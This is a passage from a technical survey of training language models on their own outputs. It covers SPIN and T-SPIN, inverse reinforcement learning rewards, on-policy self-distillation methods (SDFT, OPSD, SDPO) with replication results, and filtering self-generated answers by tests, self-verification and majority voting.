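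### Instability and regularized variants

Other researchers have had less success with repeated rounds. When Zeng and colleagues applied SPIN to a similar Mistral model, its MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round and fell to 3.29 in the second. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, ran five rounds on plain Mistral-7B. Its average over ten tests started at 48.4 and stayed between 47.8 and 49.3, while its GSM8K score went from 38.3 to 32.9 to 40.3 in consecutive rounds.

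Skipping SFT may explain part of the second result. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) paired 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1 with a small Qwen model's own answers and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Without SFT on the demonstrations first, the trained model won 46.9% of decided comparisons with the original model, no better than chance. When SFT came first, it won 82.0%, but SFT alone reached 79.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

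The *SPACE* experiments also show the problem described in the worked example. During SPIN training the margin grew, but the demonstrations became less probable, and the loss fell only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. Wang and colleagues also argue that the objective becomes flat as the model improves, since two identical texts have zero margin whatever the weights are. Long answers are rarely identical, so this can't be the whole explanation. But even when the two kinds of text are only similar in quality, the labels are nearly arbitrary and the updates mostly follow noise.

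Their remedy scores each text separately. With $r(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x))$ and equal numbers of both kinds of text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log\sigma(r(y)) - \log\sigma(-r(y'))$$

so the demonstration's probability must rise for the first term to fall. The average climbed to 52.4 over five rounds without a drop.

In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) kept SPIN's loss and regularized the process around it. They point out that SPIN's released code already does this by drawing the rejected answers from the last two versions of the model, although the published algorithm uses only the last one. Their own variant on Gemma-2B also penalizes distance from the base model. With it, drawing on two versions gave a leaderboard average of 47.6 after three rounds, compared with 46.7 for one. A strong penalty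 kept the model so close to the base that scores hardly improved.

In *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the model rewrite only a 256-token stretch of each demonstration, so the two texts differ in one place. A copy of the model, using a running average of recent weights, generated the replacements. When they used the current model instead (strict on-policy sampling), the IFEval score fell from 50.4 to 36.7. Fresh samples were an advantage in *DeepSeekMath*, where the model learned to imitate its own correct answers. Here it learns to avoid its own answers, and lowering the probability of whatever it has just become likely to write can easily destabilize it.

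### T-SPIN

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as *SPACE*, proposes a successor to SPIN called T-SPIN. It starts from a mismatch in SPIN, whose reward measures how much a text's probability has changed since the last round, whereas generation depends on the probability itself. Suppose a demonstration's log-probability rises from −200 to −198 while that of the model's own answer falls from −100 to −103. The demonstration has the higher reward, but the model is still far more likely to write its own answer. In the second round of SPIN, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability in nearly half of the training examples.

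T-SPIN drops the reference model and uses the log-probability as the reward. It also adds a third text, $y_0$, which the model wrote before the first round:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)$$

where $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, every probability is conditional on the prompt, and the usual settings are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The second term ranks the latest answers above the earliest ones, which still gives the model a direction when the latest answers resemble the demonstrations. Unlike SimPO, the loss doesn't divide by length, so a difference in length between the texts affects it directly.

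Starting from the same model as SPIN, T-SPIN raised the average score over ten tests from 38.56 to 42.56 in two rounds with 50,000 demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all 200,000 demonstrations reached 42.01, and SFT on 50,000 reached 40.65. T-SPIN was at 43.47 by the fifth round, while SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third.

T-SPIN's lead over full SFT after two rounds comes entirely from IFEval, where it scored 26.98 and SFT scored 19.31. On the other nine tests, SFT averaged 44.5 against T-SPIN's 44.3, and it did better on GSM8K (42.25 against 40.64). T-SPIN's 50,000 examples were also drawn from the 200,000 that its starting model had already been trained on, so it saves less data than it appears to.

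The SFT baseline varies between papers. Chen and colleagues found that more SFT on this dataset slightly lowered the GSM8K score, to 25.85. In the T-SPIN experiments, it raised the score from 25.85 to 42.25. Because nominally the same training gave such different results, the details of the SFT run matter more to the comparison than the half-point difference between the methods.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

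Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same pairs but trains a separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues describe a version that works like RLHF, except that the reward model learns to score demonstrations above the language model's own answers, and training alternates between the reward model and the language model. SPIN is the special case that uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model, the same simplification that DPO makes to RLHF.

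A separate reward can score new answers as the model writes them, so training isn't limited to the sampled pairs. This requires a second model in memory and more sampling. In the experiment where SPIN collapsed in its second round, this method raised the MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.33 and then to 6.60.

Developers can also inspect the reward if they keep it simple. Wiliński and colleagues limited their reward to eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a larger model. A model trained on this reward after SFT won 85.8% of decided comparisons with the original model, against 82.0% for DPO. Maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly produced a win rate of 73.8%, lower than SFT alone, so the demonstrations contributed something the larger model's scores did not.

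Their results also show that a reward can recognize demonstrations well but be only slightly better than chance at picking out a model's better answers. The reward ranked a random demonstration above a random answer by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for answers written for adults and 91% for those written for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers by that model, its choice beat a random one in only 58% of decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too alike. Many of the features that distinguish demonstrations may also have little to do with quality.

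The problem is worse in reasoning, where *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all model text as bad teaches the reward to detect style. Its method counts a model's solution as good if the final answer matches the expert's, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) still uses a critic to tell expert answers from model answers, but trains it to reason before deciding.

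## The model as its own teacher when shown the solution

SPIN and similar methods mark the model's whole answer as worse than the demonstration, even if most of the answer is fine. On-policy self-distillation uses the demonstration to correct the answer token by token. One copy of the model, the student, answers from the prompt alone. A second copy, the teacher, also has the demonstration in its prompt, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. A worked solution or an error message can replace the demonstration. All of these are privileged information, because the student won't have them at test time.

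### How the teacher scores an answer

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The teacher processes the prompt, the privileged information $z$ and the student's answer. At each position it gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes no text, so this takes a single pass through the model.
3. The training program measures the gap between the two distributions at each position.
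4. An update to the student's weights makes the gap smaller.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, write the general loss as

$$L_{\text{SD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_n D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<n})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $D$ is a divergence such as forward or reverse KL.

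Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forward KL is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085$$

The gradient with respect to the student's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) is the student's distribution minus the teacher's, or (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If each logit moved by the size of its gradient, the student's probabilities would become 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and the divergence would fall to 0.036.

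Unlike GRPO, self-distillation gives a separate correction at every position, even from a single failed answer. But the loss contains no reward, so the student improves at the task only if the teacher's preferences lead to correct answers.

### SDFT, OPSD and SDPO

Three groups published versions of the method in January 2026. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) calls its version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a name others now use for the whole family of methods. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

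| Method | Privileged information | Teacher's weights | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | A demonstration for the same prompt | Running average of the student's | SFT |
| OPSD | A reference solution | Frozen at the start | SFT and GRPO |
| SDPO | A successful attempt by the student, and execution feedback | Running average, or a mix with the initial weights | GRPO |

The choice of teacher weights matters because errors can feed back into training. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the current student as the teacher, training became unstable, and Hübotter and colleagues found that training with the same setup eventually diverged.

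### SDFT on new skills and new facts

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, calls to software tools, and clinical questions. They tested each trained model on new questions of the same kind and on six general benchmarks, to see what it had forgotten. Scores are in percent:

| Skill | New skill: base | SFT | SDFT | General average: base | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
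| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

More than half of SFT's decline in benchmark scores after chemistry training came from IFEval, where its score fell from 74.3 to 35.3. SDFT's IFEval score also fell, to 66.8, but a gain in coding partly offsets that drop in its average.

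They then trained one model on all three skills in turn. With SFT, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next, whereas with SDFT the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the new ones.

Another experiment used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the questions correctly. SFT on question–answer pairs reached 80% and SDFT 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and SDFT 98%. The teacher's prompt contained both the article and an answer. When the prompt contained only the article, SDFT's score fell to 75%. The content of the privileged information matters here because the model had no other source for the facts.

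SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. Its results also depend on how well the model can use a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but four points better with a 7B model and seven points better with a 14B model. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", and use them when no text is present.

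### OPSD on competition mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering, which is called thinking mode, or answer directly. The student wrote its training answers with thinking off, and the teacher scored them with thinking on. Zhao and colleagues tested the models with thinking on, using the school competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

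OPSD raised the 8B model's average from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 59.8% for SFT. It raised the 1.7B model's average from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO reached 37.7%. These results are from the best checkpoint. OPSD used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, and GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, although each OPSD training step takes longer than these token counts suggest.

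### SDPO on code

SDPO samples several answers to each question. If one succeeds, the teacher's prompt includes it as a correct solution. For code, the prompt can also include the error message or failed test from the student's own attempt. Hübotter and colleagues show that this amounts to policy-gradient training in which each possible token has the advantage $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$. In the example above, the three tokens would get advantages of about 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69.

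On the 131 competition problems of LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, which SDPO matched with a quarter as many generated answers. After 60 steps, SDPO's accuracy was 39.9% when the privileged information was execution feedback alone, 42.6% when it was successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both.

These scores come from the same problems the model trained on. Hübotter and colleagues used half of each problem's tests during training and all of them for the final score, a split they compare to the public and private tests of programming contests. This split can reveal a program that passes only the tests used in training, but it can't show whether the model is better at problems it didn't train on.

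### SDPO on unseen problems

In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the problems split into two equal halves, one for training and one for testing. They trained three models with each method for 200 steps and ran everything four times. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points:

| Method and test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
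| GRPO, unseen problems | +3.7 | +4.9 | +2.6 |
| SDPO, unseen problems | −2.5 | −0.5 | −9.9 |
| SDPO, training problems, tests used in training | +23.1 | +22.5 | +18.3 |
| SDPO, training problems, held-out tests | +18.4 | +17.2 | +16.7 |

SDPO kept most of its gain on new tests for the same problems. Adhinarta and colleagues suggest that a program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct and so passes the rest. The original results were therefore reproducible, but they measured how well the model had learned those particular problems.

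GRPO's gains were also mostly on its training problems. On the two Qwen models, it gained about 21 points on held-out tests for those problems, but only 4 or 5 points on unseen problems. Its advantage over SDPO is that some of its improvement carried over to unseen problems.

Half of 131 problems is about 65, so one problem is worth 1.5 points and SDPO's change of −0.5 is indistinguishable from zero. The 9.9-point drop on Olmo is much too large to dismiss this way. Such a small training set also encourages overfitting, and SDPO might do better with thousands of problems, but GRPO improved with the same data.

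### Accuracy in other subjects

The original science and tool-use experiments used separate questions for training and testing, so they did measure performance on new questions. Hübotter and colleagues reported an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO across two models. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five:

| Training subject | Same subject: base (%) | SDPO (%) | GRPO (%) | Other four subjects: SDPO (points) | GRPO (points) |
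|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO and GRPO have about the same average accuracy on the subject used for training (66.1% and 67.0%). SDPO keeps a clear lead in chemistry but ends below the untrained model on tool use. Hübotter and colleagues reported each run's highest accuracy within five hours, which would hide a later decline like this.

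SDPO training on one subject can severely reduce accuracy in others. After training on biology, accuracy on materials science fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After training on physics, tool-use accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, although results varied widely across the four runs. With GRPO, accuracy in the other subjects barely changed.

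### Whether the teacher needs the solution

OPSD's teacher differed from its student in two ways, since it had the solution and it was in thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these separately. They gave the teacher the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem, with its thinking mode on or off. The scores are Qwen3-8B's averages over the three competitions, taken from the best checkpoint in each test mode:

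| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student tested with thinking off (%) | Student tested with thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| On | Correct | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| On | None | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| On | Another problem's | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Off | Correct | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| Off | None | 20.4 | 64.5 |
| Off | Another problem's | 19.1 | 64.9 |

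With thinking on, every version gained about the same amount, even when the teacher had no extra information and ran in the same mode as the student. So a two-point gain in this test is poor evidence that the student learned anything from the solutions.

With thinking turned off, the students' accuracy rose only when the teacher was in thinking mode, and it rose most when the teacher had no solution. The students had learned to think at length in the mode meant for direct answers. In up to 70% of their responses, they wrote the marker that ends a thinking section, even though the prompt had already closed that section. Their responses were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before. Ordinary SFT on the worked solutions, written by a stronger model, taught this behaviour even better, and accuracy reached 50.0%.

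Adhinarta and colleagues also print the teacher's probabilities for part of one student answer, and these hardly change when they remove the solution. This is a single example, however, and the 11-point gap between the correct solution and no solution suggests that the extra text does affect training, in this case harmfully. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, benefited from a worked solution, even one to a different problem. A thinking teacher raised its thinking-off average from 10.1% to 12.3% with no solution, 19.5% with the correct solution, and 22.1% with another problem's solution.

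Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They gave the teacher a worked solution to another problem and told it that this was not a hint for the current one. With both copies of Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 55.8%, compared with 45.0% when the teacher had the correct solution. Across three models and three competitions, the unrelated solution gave the higher average accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. Physics solutions lowered accuracy, and many of the student's answers became endless repetition.

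Non-thinking teachers raised scores substantially in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments but hardly at all in Adhinarta and colleagues'. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' control runs, a 4B student fell from 23.2% to 1.2% on AIME 2024 when its teacher was in the same mode and was given only the problem. This looks odd because two identical models with identical prompts make identical predictions, so the student should have had almost nothing to learn. Something else in the setup, such as a difference in how the program formatted the two prompts, probably caused the drop. Even so, both groups found that OPSD's gains in mathematics do not require the correct solution.

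### Comparing gradients

Shenfeld and colleagues justify self-distillation by assuming that a model with a demonstration in its prompt approximates the best next version of the model. That version is $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, the same reweighting that underlies DPO, with $R$ as the reward. If the teacher really were $\pi^*$, distillation would follow the reward. The gradient of the reverse KL is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi^*(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the student's answers. The logarithm equals a constant minus $R(y)/\beta$, and the constant drops out because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages zero. What remains is

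$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi^*) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]$$

so reducing the divergence increases the expected reward.

As evidence for the assumption, Shenfeld and colleagues report that their model solved 42% of tool-use problems alone and 100% with a demonstration. With the demonstration, its predictions also stayed closer to the original model's than an SFT model's did. But a model that can produce the right answer when shown a solution may still be bad at recognising which parts of another answer are wrong. Adhinarta and colleagues cite two studies in which the informed teacher did not reliably distinguish the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

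They tested the consequence by computing each method's update on training problems and measuring its cosine similarity to the direction that most increases reward on held-out problems. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means that a small step along the update would lower the held-out reward. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO had similarities of 0.121, 0.070 and 0.422 on the three models, while SDPO had −0.167, 0.013 and 0.062. In mathematics, all 24 OPSD variants on Qwen3 models had negative values, from −0.205 to −0.067. On Olmo, neither method's value differed clearly from zero.

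Self-distillation gives a much steadier signal than GRPO. Its gradients were nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. In these experiments, however, self-distillation's gradients mostly pointed in an unhelpful direction.

The gradient comparison describes only a small step from the starting model. SFT on the mathematics solutions also had a negative value on Qwen3-8B (−0.075), yet it raised the thinking-off score by 30 points because it switched the model to a different way of answering. The gradients are better evidence that the teacher does not resemble $\pi^*$ than of what the final score will be.

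### Faster early learning

SDPO learns the training problems faster at first. After 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison ended, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% on them with SDPO and 43.8% with GRPO, but GRPO overtook SDPO at around step 160. On unseen problems, SDPO was already behind at step 80, scoring 30.1% to GRPO's 33.3%. The other two models also scored lower on unseen problems with SDPO than with GRPO at that step.

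For coding, the speed claim therefore holds only on the problems used in training. For biology, chemistry and physics, it also holds on new questions in the same subject. In those sciences, SDPO could be useful to a developer who needs a narrow model quickly and doesn't mind worse performance elsewhere.

### Forgetting

The evidence that SDFT forgets less than SFT still stands, because Adhinarta and colleagues tested OPSD and SDPO but not SDFT. Some of SDFT's benefit comes from training on the student's own answers. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on text written by the informed teacher. That student did better than one trained on the original demonstrations but worse than one trained with SDFT.

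Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Learning without Overwriting*. They model reasoning as a route through a graph in which most steps are routine and a few are difficult. The teacher's hint names only the difficult steps. They prove that self-distillation then changes the model only at the difficult steps, whereas SFT changes it at every step along the demonstrated route and can overwrite routine steps that earlier tasks need. The proof assumes that tasks conflict only at routine steps and that the original model already handles routine steps well.

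A full worked solution is less selective than such a hint. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a reference solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including those the student already got right. The theory may therefore explain short hints better than it explains OPSD's usual setup.

The evidence on how much SDPO causes forgetting conflicts. Hübotter and colleagues found that after training on LiveCodeBench, the SDPO model averaged 42.4% on general tests, compared with 41.8% for GRPO and 43.5% for the original model. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO lost 7 to 17 points after science training, while GRPO lost none. Different tests and longer training could explain some of the discrepancy. *Denser ≠ Better*, a 2026 study that Robert and Qader summarize, agrees with Adhinarta and colleagues. It found that in continual learning, SDPO specialized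 quickly and then collapsed, while GRPO-style training retained more. Self-distillation can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning even when it causes less than SFT.

A simpler method also reduces forgetting. In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write 10,000 question-answer pairs before training, then mixed them with 10,000 task examples for ordinary SFT. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 75.8% to 51.5% after training on task data alone, but only to 68.2% with the mixture. The mixture did not prevent all forgetting. Accuracy on Chinese university entrance questions fell from 39.0% to 29.8% with the mixture, compared with 19.9% after training on task data alone.

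The pairs worked best when the model had written them itself. In another version of the experiment, Llama-3-8B scored 74.2% on GSM8K with its own pairs, 72.8% with pairs from the much larger Llama-3-70B and 62.4% with pairs from a Qwen model. Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with SDFT, so it is unclear whether SDFT's advantage justifies the extra computation.

### Loss of diversity

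Self-distillation can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve in several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Robert and Qader cite a study in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. In the LiveCodeBench replication, Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

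One cause is that a teacher shown the solution doesn't need to express uncertainty, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to use these words less, even though they often come before a change of approach. Its answers therefore become shorter, averaging less than a third the length of GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues regard as more efficient reasoning. That may be true for multiple-choice science questions, but another study in Robert and Qader's review found relative losses of up to 17% for models that already reason at length.

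Another cause is the choice of solution in the teacher's prompt, which SDPO takes from the student's own successes. If 80% of the successes on a problem use one method and 20% use another, a random choice shows the teacher the first method four times as often, and training then makes that method even more common.

The loss doesn't always occur. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT improved pass@k for every $k$ they tested, up to 128. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, OPSD raised pass@12 on all three competitions for the 4B and 8B models but lowered it on two of the three for the 1.7B model.

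Researchers have proposed several remedies, and Robert and Qader find no consensus on which is best. Kara and Ersoy replaced the reference solution with a critique that copies the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. Their method's accuracy was 5.3 points higher than OPSD's and 16.1 points higher than GRPO's, but it requires a critic model to write the critiques. Other methods keep GRPO's reward and use the teacher only to decide which tokens get more credit.

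Adhinarta and colleagues did not test these newer methods. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted mixture of GRPO's and SDPO's advantages, which helped their smallest model and slightly hurt the larger ones. But they scored the models on the same LiveCodeBench problems used for training, so the experiment can't show whether adding a reward would prevent the losses on unseen problems.

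## Filtering self-generated answers with tests, votes or nothing

Self-distillation with a solution corrects an answer token by token, but a simpler approach is to keep or discard whole answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a filter removes some of them, and SFT or reinforcement learning makes the rest more probable. The model writes all the text, so what it learns depends mostly on the filter.

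Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts answer $y$. The accepted answers then follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,a(y')}$$

and SFT moves the model towards it. If the filter accepts only correct answers, so does the target. If it accepts everything, the target is the model as it already stands, and training has nothing to change on average. Most filters fall in between. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the filter accepts all of those plus 10% of the wrong ones. Then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08), or 71%, of the training answers are correct. This share is the filter's precision. Its recall is the share of correct answers that it keeps, here 100%.

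### STaR and rejection sampling

The oldest filter for reasoning compares the final answer with a known one. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) has a model write out its reasoning for a set of problems, fine-tunes it on the solutions that reach the right answer, and repeats this with the improved model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when the model can't solve a problem, STaR also shows it the answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. The general method of sampling many answers and training on those that pass a check is called rejection sampling.

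Like GRPO with a checked reward, filtering by final answer reinforces bad reasoning that happens to end correctly, and it accepts nothing when every attempt fails. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems and, in a parallel run, on solutions by the stronger gpt-oss-120b, with the same check on the final answer. They then tested 22 competition problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the stronger model's solutions improved accuracy on 8 to 11 of these problems, while three forms of self-training improved accuracy on zero to two. An exact filter therefore doesn't make up for a model rarely producing correct answers.

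### How strict a check needs to be

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested how much the strictness of an automated check matters. They had Qwen3-14B write complete video games for the Godot engine from one-paragraph descriptions. They first fine-tuned the model on 111 reference games, then ran three rounds of self-training. In each round, the latest model wrote eight candidates per description, and a program launched each one. The researchers added the games that started without any error to the reference games and trained the original model afresh on the combined set.

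On 25 descriptions from genres absent from training, the share of candidates that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. Three repeats with other random seeds ended at 43.7% on average. The gains compounded because later models wrote better training material. When Zhou and colleagues used 67 self-written games, the same number as in the first round, but took them from a later model, the launch rate was 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

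A more lenient check, which only opens the project and ignores script errors, accepted 887 of the first model's 888 candidates, while the strict check accepted only 73. One round of training on 67 games from the lenient check left the launch rate at 8.6%, no better than before. Zhou and colleagues didn't run more rounds, so they didn't directly test whether the effects would accumulate, but the first round produced no gain for later rounds to add to. Adding 67 duplicates of reference games lowered the rate to 5.6%, so the extra volume of text doesn't explain the strict check's success.

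The strict check tests only whether a game starts. According to a separate judge not used in training, the number of games that both launched and matched their description rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates after self-training, so the games improved in a way the filter didn't test. But the launch rate grew faster, so the share of launched games that matched their description fell from more than half to about a third.

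Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B on programming problems that have hidden tests. Each filter supplied 1,300 answers. Training on answers that passed every test raised accuracy on unseen problems from 20.4% to 25.5%. Training on answers that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.1 points. Training on answers that only had valid syntax did not raise accuracy, and it lowered the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts by 3.2 points.

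They then held the number of answers fixed and varied only the share that was correct. The gain was 7.4 points with 100% correct answers, 5.4 with 75%, 3.6 with 50% and 1.9 with 25%, almost exactly proportional to that share. Recall mattered far less, since hiding three quarters of the correct candidates from the filter made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set. This holds for SFT, which ignores rejected answers, but GRPO makes them less probable, so rejecting a correct answer does harm.

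### The model's own verification

Many questions have neither a stored answer nor a test. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used the model itself as the filter. Qwen3 models wrote eight answers to each question in large sets of mathematics, science and coding questions, without any reference solutions. The same model then checked each answer in three ways:

1. It guessed the question from the answer alone and compared the guess with the real question.
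2. It checked the facts and the logic.
3. It judged whether the answer was correct.

Each check ran five times, and an answer had to pass all 15 to enter the training set.

Qwen3-4B improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT 2025. Its average gain over two tests per subject was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. (The abstract's figures of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 are the sums of the gains on the two tests.) The 8B model's average gains were 4.6, 2.7 and 5.0 points. The 0.6B model gained less on average than the 4B model in every subject and got slightly worse on one science test.

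The coding results show most clearly that the filter was necessary. When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on unfiltered answers, it scored lower than it had before training on both versions of LiveCodeBench. They had already removed incomplete answers from this set, so the drop came from answers that looked complete.

Repeated checks can raise precision even if each one is weak. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a single check passes 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. One check gives a precision of 58%. If answers must pass all five of five independent checks, 77% of the correct ones remain but only 17% of the wrong ones, so precision rises to 82%. The loss of recall matters little if the model writes enough answers, as Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest. Lee and Liang likewise found that strict verification worked best with eight answers per question and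 could leave too little training data with fewer.

The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a model that has learned a falsehood can accept it all five times. Asking different questions about an answer helps somewhat. When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with a plain question about correctness, also asked five times, the gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 points to 4.9.

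They also used the three checks at test time to choose among the untrained model's answers. With up to 168 model calls per problem, the untrained 4B model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, close to the trained model's 69.3% with one call. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from making the model write, on the first attempt, the kind of answer its own checks would select.

### Majority voting

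Voting is a filter that takes fewer resources. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual justification that if each answer is independently correct with a probability above 0.5, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Below 0.5, the vote can still be right if the wrong answers are scattered, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

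A model might give the right answer to one problem with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability at most 0.1. On a second problem, it might give the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. With 32 votes per problem, that wrong answer wins about nine times in ten, and training on it makes it more probable in the next round. If training on each problem continues until all answers agree, mean accuracy rises from 0.35 to 0.5, but the model is then always wrong on the second problem.

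Mean accuracy has then risen to 0.5, but the model never produces the right answer to the second problem, so more voting can't recover it. Before training, eight attempts at that problem would have included the right answer 94% of the time.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified model of training on a single problem. Unless training rewards variety strongly enough, the model settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. Such a reward can keep the right answer among the samples, but if it treats all answers alike, it can't overturn a wrong majority. On MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1.

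In practice, a model trains on many problems at once with one set of weights, which makes wrong votes much less harmful. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and other problems cause the rest. If correct labels push the weights in a shared direction and wrong labels push them in unrelated directions, the errors mostly cancel. A hundred wrong labels then add up to a push about ten times as large as one label's, compared with a hundred times for the same number of correct labels.

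Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models and found that the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within measurement error. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but a small step along the vote-based update still raised the probability of the right answer on 82% of them. Later in training, the majority answer on unseen problems switched from wrong to right about three times as often as sampling noise would produce.

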